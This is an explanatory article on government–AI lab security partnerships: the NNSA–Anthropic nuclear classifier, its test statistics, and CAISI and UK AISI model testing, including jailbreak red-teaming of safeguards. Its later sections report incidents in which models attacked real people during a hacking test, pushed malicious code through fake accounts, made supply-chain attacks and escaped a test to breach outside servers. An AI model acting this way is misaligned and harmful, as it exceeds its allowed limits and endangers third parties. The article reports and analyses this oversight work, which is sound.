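# The NNSA–Anthropic partnership and the debate over government security partnerships with AI labs

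## What did the NNSA and Anthropic do together?

Since 2024, the US and British governments have worked with the companies that make frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, to test them for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with weapons or hacking. In one of the earliest partnerships, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) examined the American company Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk, then helped the company build a filter that identifies conversations about making nuclear weapons. Other public bodies and AI companies have made arrangements on quite different terms. People argue about all these arrangements, disagreeing over whether outsiders can trust a test that a company and a state run together, partly in secret, and how much say the state should have over the companies.

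Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes the NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. The agency is part of the Department of Energy and also works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to other states and groups. It relies on the department's national laboratories for technical work, and three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) do the nuclear weapons work.

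Anthropic needed a partner like the NNSA because of a problem specific to nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model could help someone build a bomb, a tester has to ask it hard questions about bomb design and judge the answers. An Anthropic employee can check an answer against a textbook, but the people who know whether a particular dimension or material would work in a real weapon have security clearances, and the law forbids them to tell anyone without one. Even confirming that an answer is right could reveal a secret.

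The Atomic Energy Act is unusually broad. It lets the government treat information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If an AI company tested its own model thoroughly and got a good weapon design out of it, the transcript might be restricted in a similar way.

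### Red-teaming Claude in a classified cloud

The testing began in April 2024, though some accounts date the formal partnership to February 2024. According to Anthropic, it was the first frontier lab to have a model evaluated with the NNSA and the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment, meaning a computer system approved for material classified at that level. The setting matters for the quality of the test because a weapons specialist could not safely type in a question that drew on secret knowledge over an ordinary commercial connection.

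The NNSA red-teamed Claude, a method in which experts try to make a system do harm in order to find its weaknesses. Axios made the work public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and was to continue with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme running through February 2025. Amazon Web Services, already a partner of Anthropic, helped prepare Claude for government use. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

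Government policy was moving in the same direction. In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) agreed to lead classified and unclassified evaluations of AI models for nuclear and radiological threats, both before and after release. It agreed to perform evaluations for chemical and biological threats, but not to lead them. In October 2024, about six months after Anthropic's pilot began, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

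### From a list of warning signs to a filter

After a year of red-teaming to measure the risk, the NNSA and Anthropic developed a classifier to address it, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories. This one labels nuclear conversations concerning or benign while they are in progress, much as a spam filter sorts email.

The NNSA's main contribution was a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency based the list on what its red-teamers had learned and wrote it at a classification level low enough to share with Anthropic's staff. This is probably the cleverest part of the arrangement, because Anthropic's engineers could build a working filter from a description of what someone seeking nuclear secrets tends to ask about, without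 learning the secrets themselves.

Then the two sides had to check that the filter worked, and here each had something it could not show the other. The NNSA could not release classified material to serve as test cases. Anthropic, for its part, had promised to protect its users' data, so it could not hand their real conversations to a weapons agency. They got round this with synthetic prompts, which are invented messages written to resemble real ones. The procedure, as Anthropic describes it, went roughly like this:

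1. The NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. From these Anthropic generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with a label for the category it belonged to.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and ran the cycle again.

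The weak point of this design is the loop, because if engineers tune a classifier on its mistakes on a set of prompts, its score on those prompts will improve faster than its performance on new ones. A fair final test needs prompts that the engineers did not use for tuning. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the published figures come from such a set, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the synthetic prompts as used for both training and testing.

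### What the test figures imply

In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Neither party has released a breakdown of that total, but one can be estimated from the published percentages. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were harmful. The number of misses must be a whole number, and if the total was in the low 300s, only 12 fits both percentages. The test would then have had 312 to 319 prompts, about 230 of them harmful and 79 to 90 benign.

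So "zero false positives" means no errors on some 80 prompts. That is a good result on a small sample. Suppose that the classifier's true false-positive rate, the share of benign conversations it wrongly flags, is *p*. The chance of its getting through 80 benign prompts without a single error is (1 − *p*) to the power of 80, and this stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3.7%. By the usual statistical standard, then, the test cannot rule out a classifier that wrongly flags one benign nuclear conversation in 27. (The detection rate has its own margin: 12 misses in about 230 are compatible with a true miss rate of anything from 3% to 9%.)

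Whether a false-positive rate of 3.7% is tolerable depends on how rare the harmful conversations are, and Anthropic calls nuclear conversations on AI systems "rare but high-stakes". If, for illustration, one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, 100,000 such conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many innocent conversations it would also flag at several possible false-positive rates.

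| True false-positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | 95 | 2.5% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 95 | 90% |

Every row of the table is consistent with the published test. In the top row, a reviewer would read about 39 false alarms for each real case, while in the bottom row nearly every flag would be a real case. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

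For the same reason, the headline accuracy figure of 96% is not very informative, since accuracy depends on the mix of prompts that should and shouldn't be flagged. A filter that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate on the test set, and one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the imagined traffic above. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are more useful measures, but the test measured only the detection rate with much precision.

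### The trial on real conversations

Anthropic had a better source of evidence about false alarms because it had already deployed the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic. It called this an experimental addition to its safeguards and did not disclose the percentage.

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations from people who were only discussing the news. The test prompts had been clear examples of one category or the other, but Anthropic found that real conversations often fall in between. A second step, which the company calls hierarchical summarization, caught these mistakes. Its systems review several flagged conversations together, and the extra context allowed them to recognise the exchanges as talk about current events.

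This partly addresses the worry about base rates. A first filter can be wrong quite often if a second one easily removes its mistakes and a flag does nothing to the user in the meantime. The accounts differ a little on what a flag does. Anthropic wrote of monitoring and identifying conversations, while Exchange Monitor understood that the company was working on blocking the concerning ones. Blocking would make each false alarm more harmful, since a physics student would lose an answer. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms there were or what share of them the second step removed, so outsiders cannot fill in the right row of the table.

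The only true alarm Anthropic described involved its own staff. Its red-teamers were doing routine tests with deliberately alarming prompts, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the prompts weren't written for this classifier, but the red-teamers were still professionals imitating malicious users. Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real user seeking help with a weapon, which may only mean that such users are very rare.

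Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

### Is there anything to guard?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a more basic objection. According to the institute's summary, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal, and a classifier that stops it from revealing them is irrelevant. She calls the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater".

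Her premise about the data is plausible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists training data from public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It is hard to see how classified weapon designs would lawfully get into that data.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. Phillips had no access to secrets either, yet the government classified what he put together from open sources. A model that reasons well about physics could in principle do the same, and models now reason about physics far better than Claude 3 Sonnet did. In Khlaaf's favor, building a bomb from a design also requires enriched uranium or plutonium and the skill to work it, neither of which a chatbot supplies.

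In its announcement of the classifier, Anthropic explained that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. It did not claim there that Claude already could. The Princeton CITP essay quotes an earlier statement from October 2024, in which Anthropic recalled warning that real risks from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks might be two to three years off, and judged that they had since come substantially closer. On this view, it makes sense to build the filter before it is needed, and building it early has little downside.

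The filter also has a use to which Khlaaf's objection does not apply. It reacts to what a user is trying to find out, whether or not Claude can answer. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot how to shape a plutonium core is of interest to the authorities even if every reply is wrong. But this is an argument for surveillance of users, whereas Anthropic has mostly argued that Claude is dangerous.

NNSA specialists, who had the secret knowledge needed to judge Claude's answers, spent a year finding out what it could tell them about nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, citing the sensitivity of the testing, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The August 2025 announcement did not include the risk indicators or the test prompts. There are good reasons for withholding this information. Publishing the indicators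 would tell people what to avoid typing, and publishing a finding that Claude was right about some detail of a weapon would confirm that detail.

Still, Anthropic publishes far more about other weapons. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card reports that biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. The card also gives the model's scores on two long virology tasks (0.81 and 0.87) and the score that Anthropic treats as notable (0.80). No comparable figure is public for the NNSA's tests, so a reader cannot tell whether the classifier guards against a serious danger or a hypothetical one.

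### The partnership since 2026

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a broader multi-year partnership with the Energy Department under the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. It listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department. The phrase is consistent with the classifier being finished, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the NNSA had stopped testing new models. Anthropic had said in August that this testing would continue.

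On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over the military's use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave them six months to phase Claude out, which would have run to the end of August. The order also applied to the nuclear laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

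There appears to be no public outcome of that review, and no public statement that the NNSA's work with Anthropic has ended or resumed. The classifier can operate whether or not that work continues, since it runs inside Anthropic's own systems and the company already has the indicators. Work that needs people with security clearances is more vulnerable, namely red-teaming newer and far more capable models and revising the list of indicators as those models change what a would-be bomb-maker might ask.

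Anthropic's safety documents provide weak evidence about whether the tests have ended. The contents list of the card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the corresponding heading covers only chemical and biological risks, and no other heading in the contents mentions nuclear ones. That could reflect an end to the tests or, just as easily, a change in how Anthropic organises its reporting, given that the NNSA's findings were secret even when the partnership was going well.

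## How do other government arrangements with AI labs differ?

In January 2025, while NNSA specialists were still testing what information about nuclear weapons Claude could provide, the national laboratories agreed to use models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The laboratories use OpenAI's model as a research tool, whereas the NNSA tested Anthropic's for danger. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because OpenAI's involves the same agency and a classified computer. The US Commerce Department and the British government also test unreleased models, mostly for non-nuclear dangers and with different kinds of access and secrecy.

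### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI committed to working with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The o-series models reason through a problem in steps before they answer, which suits them to scientific questions. Researchers from the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. OpenAI said there were about 15,000 scientists across the national laboratories. This figure is best read as the pool of possible users, because OpenAI did not say how many would get access and the Venado installation serves only the three weapons laboratories.

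OpenAI's list of uses was mostly civilian, covering disease, energy, the power grid and basic physics. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said more directly on the same day that the purpose was national security research and that Venado would move to a classified network.

The move happened within months, and by August Venado was running o3, a newer model in the series. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed guardrails against biological threats and the study of ageing plutonium among the planned uses. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories have had to use calculations and smaller experiments to work out whether the decades-old plutonium in the country's warheads will still behave as designed.

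In January, OpenAI had described the laboratories' nuclear programme as one for reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. This is accurate but omits the upkeep of America's own warheads. The company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not publish the criteria for this review or say whether its researchers could refuse a use, so outsiders can't judge how much the review restricts the work.

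This review matters more than it would with an ordinary customer. OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT for misuse, but it is hard to see how it could do so on a classified network, where only people with clearances may read the questions and answers. Any control OpenAI has over its model at Los Alamos probably comes from reviewing projects in advance.

If Claude had given an NNSA red-teamer a correct, detailed answer about the plutonium in a weapon, that would have been a warning and a reason to build safeguards, whereas a scientist using OpenAI's model on Venado to ask about plutonium wants such an answer. The bad outcome at Los Alamos is a wrong answer that nobody catches. That would damage the research but have no direct bearing on whether OpenAI could sell the model to the public, which it was already doing.

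The companies don't fall neatly into separate groups, and a national laboratory can test a company's models while also being its customer. OpenAI had earlier worked with Los Alamos to assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and staff across Lawrence Livermore had access to Claude before the president's order of February 2026.

In December 2025, OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a memorandum of understanding that covers several areas, including the Genesis Mission, the science programme that Anthropic joined the same month. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the memorandum provides for sharing information and leaves particular projects to later agreements. The collaboration also gives OpenAI access to expertise that would be expensive to hire. At an event across nine laboratories, more than 1,000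 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback for use in future systems.

### The US testing agreements

The Commerce Department's agreements are closer to the NNSA's work with Anthropic, because their purpose is to find out what a model can do, preferably before its public release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S.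 AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding, so either company could have withheld a model without breaking a contract.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that CAISI would serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Voluntary agreements with developers remained part of its job. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, to CAISSI; the last two letters stand for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

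NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include assessing rival countries' AI and guarding American technology against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. The centre's own tests for national security risks concentrate on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not among its examples, which is consistent with the 2024 memorandum between the Commerce and Energy departments that gave Energy the lead on testing AI for nuclear risks.

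CAISI signed agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST did not say what had changed. The focus of its press releases shifted from mostly safety in 2024 to mostly national security and international competition in 2026, but the testers may be doing much the same work as before.

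The 2026 announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives more detail about access. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do, which a refusal would hide. If the public version of a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester does not learn whether it could have helped. That ability matters because a criminal might later get round the safeguards or steal the model. Tests with the safeguards on can then show how difficult they are to get round.

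The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. An interagency group of specialists, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were on advanced models that were still unreleased, but NIST did not separate the tests done before release from those done afterwards. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year. The British institute has about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

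Little of CAISI's work on American models is public. The assessments NIST lists since June 2025 are of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, so CAISI can test them without an agreement. ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. When an American model does badly, the developer and government officials find out, and the developer decides what to do. NIST hopes the result will be "voluntary product improvements".

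An agreement can also focus as much on testing methods as on any particular model. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared procedures and datasets with NIST for probing how AI systems fail or could be misused. At the same time, Microsoft announced a British agreement to work with UK AISI on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and to study how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

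### Britain's access to unreleased models

The British government set up UK AISI after hosting an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. UK AISI and its U.S. counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published reports on both models at the end of 2024.

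UK AISI depends on the companies' consent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has signed memoranda with several developers, and those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all expressly voluntary and not legally binding. Their commitments are also limited. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for continued joint research into the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists a new programme for sharing technical information among the things the collaboration "may include". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) has the firmest wording. It runs for 36 months and gives UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models.

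None of the three memoranda contains an explicit promise of access before release, so that access must rest on working relationships or on separate, unpublished agreements. The memoranda also cover many matters unrelated to testing. For example, OpenAI is to help find ways to build AI infrastructure in Britain, and Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum.

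UK AISI publishes far more about American models than CAISI does. AISI's tests in May 2024 covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the ability to act as an autonomous agent and the strength of safeguards. It has since added tests of misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people responsible for it. AISI has published an alignment evaluation of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and a report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

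In September 2026 the institute reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. These attacks tamper with software or services that other people's systems rely on. Publishing this finding is some evidence that UK AISI is willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs, though outsiders can't tell what other findings it may have withheld.

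UK AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Outside testing is therefore risky too, because it gives a powerful model the chance to do something dangerous and relies on the tester to contain it.

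In September 2026 it became clear that British access depended on the US government as well as on the companies. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI, and Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that it wanted an American review first. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. There is some logic to this, because a model that is good at finding software flaws threatens any unpatched system, and wider access creates more chances for a leak.

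Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with the British before release (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The British memoranda would not have prevented a longer interruption.

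### Findings that led to fixes

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the best public example of what such testing achieves. Over about a year, both institutes tested the company's constitutional classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). They did some of this testing before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

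Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filters and models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also supplied documents on the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. A real attacker would normally have none of this. The scores are especially useful because a tester whose attack fails can see how close it came and adjust the attack. A filter that holds up against someone with that much help will probably hold up against most people without it.

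The testers found several ways past the filters, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic says it patched particular weaknesses and restructured its safeguards in response to one attack, because a patch for that attack alone would have left similar ones open. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

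Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that the system works, but it gains little by inventing flaws in its own product, and the flaws it lists are specific. Its account is less helpful on what happens when a finding is inconvenient. Anthropic does not mention delaying or cancelling any release because of the tests. Some of the flaws were found only after deployment, so the public version must have had them for a time.

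Another difference is that the secrets Anthropic shared in the jailbreak tests were its own, while those in the nuclear work were the government's. Once Anthropic had fixed a flaw, it was free to describe it in general terms. This is probably a large part of why the public knows so much more about the jailbreak tests than about the nuclear ones.

### Who can stop a release?

Judging by their public terms, none of these arrangements gives a government the right to stop a company from releasing a model. Officials can warn the developer, which has reason to take the warning seriously because the government is also a potential customer.

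Other US government arrangements with AI labs cover who can use new models and how their safety is checked. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. In July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In a newer voluntary commitment, six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

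The table compares the four arrangements on their own terms, leaving aside any pressure that a government might apply by other means.

| | NNSA and Anthropic | National laboratories and OpenAI | CAISI and developers | UK AISI and developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Test Claude for nuclear risk; build a filter | Use OpenAI's models for research, including national security work | Test models for threats to national security | Test models and safeguards; research AI risks |
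| **Access** | Red-teamers question Claude in a Top Secret environment | Scientists at three laboratories share a model on Venado | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Models before release, plus non-public safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **Secrecy** | Findings and risk indicators withheld | Work takes place on a classified network | Classified testing possible | Companies' non-public details protected |
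| **Publication** | Summary results for the filter only | General descriptions of uses | Few results on American models | Frequent reports, some unflattering to companies |
| **Legal force** | Terms not public | Terms not public | Voluntary | Voluntary; memoranda not legally binding |
| **Power to stop a release** | None announced | None; the models were already on sale | None | None |

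## Can outsiders trust tests that governments and companies run together?

None of these government bodies can stop a company from releasing a model, so much of a test's public value comes from what people learn from it. Outsiders can rarely repeat the test, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who ran it. Critics give three reasons for doubt: testers may depend too heavily on the companies for access, they may have come to serve the industry they are meant to check (regulatory capture), and they may keep so much secret that nobody else can verify their work. The events of 2026 support the worry about secrecy much more clearly than the worry about capture.

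### How much do testers depend on the companies?

A company that volunteers a model for testing has a say in how the test is run. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told developers that they had to decide "whether, when and on what terms to participate" in the review that President Trump set up in June 2026. The law firm expected developers to negotiate which materials they hand over, how long the government keeps those materials and who else sees them. Each of these terms affects what a tester can find. A tester with two days and a finished product will probably find less than one with a month and a version without safeguards.

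Testers also rely on the developer for most of their tools. Only the developer can supply a version of a closed model with its safeguards removed, or the internal scores that helped the British and American institutes attack Anthropic's filters. If a company gave testers a weaker model than the one it planned to sell, they might not notice until they could compare it with the public version.

Money limits how far government testing institutes can reduce their dependence on developers. Neither CAISI's $10 million a year nor UK AISI's larger budget would come close to paying for a frontier model of its own. The agencies that the June order put in charge of classified testing include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity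 Policy* (2026). An agency that is short of experts will rely more on those who work for the developer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake under the June order, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a high-risk model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from the developers they would assess.

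Using testers that take no money from a company would help, but they can still have a stake in it. Los Alamos, for example, is a federally funded research centre whose scientists use OpenAI's models. Independence is also a concern in the NNSA's work with Anthropic, since no third party is known to have examined the classifier's results.

### What UK AISI published about Mythos 5

The best evidence that a government tester can criticise a partner comes from a UK AISI test that went wrong in July 2026. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers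 and discovered that some of the models were acting against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to a passage from the institute's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

AISI (2026) wrote in October that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

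The institute had run the challenge 122 times and found that models acted against real targets in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such cases in Mythos 5's 43 runs. If the two counts use the same definition, Mythos 5 did this in 21% of its runs, while all the other models combined did it in one of 79, or about 1%. The conditions may not have been identical for every model, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

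UK AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation, a belief that developers could otherwise use as an excuse.

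The August disclosure is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it might seem, because the models had contacted outsiders, who could have gone public themselves. The institute also had a reason to study the model's faults, since these shifted some of the blame away from its own loose containment. The October findings are stronger evidence, because the institute published them when it had good reason to avoid annoying American developers. They came out on 23 October, less than two weeks after news that those developers could again share unreleased models with it. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, so readers could compare the two.

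### Have the companies captured their testers?

Capture would be worse than dependence, because a captured agency would not want to publish bad news even if it could. Shared personnel might lead to capture, since most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI to lead research. The institute has still published awkward findings about OpenAI's models.

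Political links are more troubling. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. The Brennan Center cites media reports that even after leaving, he helped persuade Trump to postpone the June order, and that he dropped his opposition after officials cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. It adds that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

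Some agencies are customers of the companies they test. A national laboratory that relies on Claude or an OpenAI model has reason to want the model to stay available, but also to want to know its faults. No laboratory is publicly known to have tested a supplier leniently. In 2026, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Commerce Department restricted access to two of the company's models. Those actions are hard to reconcile with a simple theory of capture, in which agencies serve the interests of the companies they oversee. But a government that is hostile to one company can still help its rivals. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department apparently acted after another company told it about a weakness in the models' restrictions.

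A company can also use official cooperation as advertising, and Anthropic plainly did. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* presented the NNSA project as a demonstration of how such partnerships make AI models "more reliable and trustworthy for all their users". The published evidence was the small synthetic test and a general statement that the classifier worked well on real conversations. Anthropic did not claim that the NNSA had certified Claude as safe, but a casual reader could easily get that impression.

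Finally, rules may suit the firms that officials discussed them with. The White House briefed leading developers before the June order and invited their chief executives to the signing. It later previewed the detailed framework to selected companies, and The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* makes a related free-market argument that government licensing can protect established companies from competition.

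The moat argument is weaker than it appears. Axios' *Scoop* reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it excludes open models, which anyone can download, and that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it too. A small developer that doesn't have to submit its models avoids that burden, but it may still lose out as a customer if larger firms get powerful models weeks earlier.

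### Who has the models and who has the secrets?

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who called the nuclear classifier security theater, also worries that these partnerships give largely unregulated private companies access to sensitive national security data. The NNSA seems to have taken some care over this by sharing risk indicators instead of the secrets behind them. Still, Anthropic now has those indicators, which distill what weapons specialists consider important.

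Khlaaf's concern applies more strongly to the laboratories' everyday use of AI. OpenAI collected feedback from government scientists and could learn a good deal from it about how weapons laboratories approach problems, even if none of it is classified.

In a statement that Exchange Monitor quoted, Anthropic replied that a private company would struggle to assess nuclear risks alone. This seems right in the nuclear case. The NNSA, meanwhile, has no frontier model, so a critic who wants the testing done at all has to accept some cooperation between AI companies and the officials who hold nuclear secrets.

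This argument is less convincing as a reason to let the same two parties grade the work and decide what to publish, and it applies less well outside nuclear weapons. After OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and published their own analysis within roughly six weeks of the incident, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). OpenAI still controlled their access, but the investigation did not require government secrets.

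### The June order and the unpublished framework

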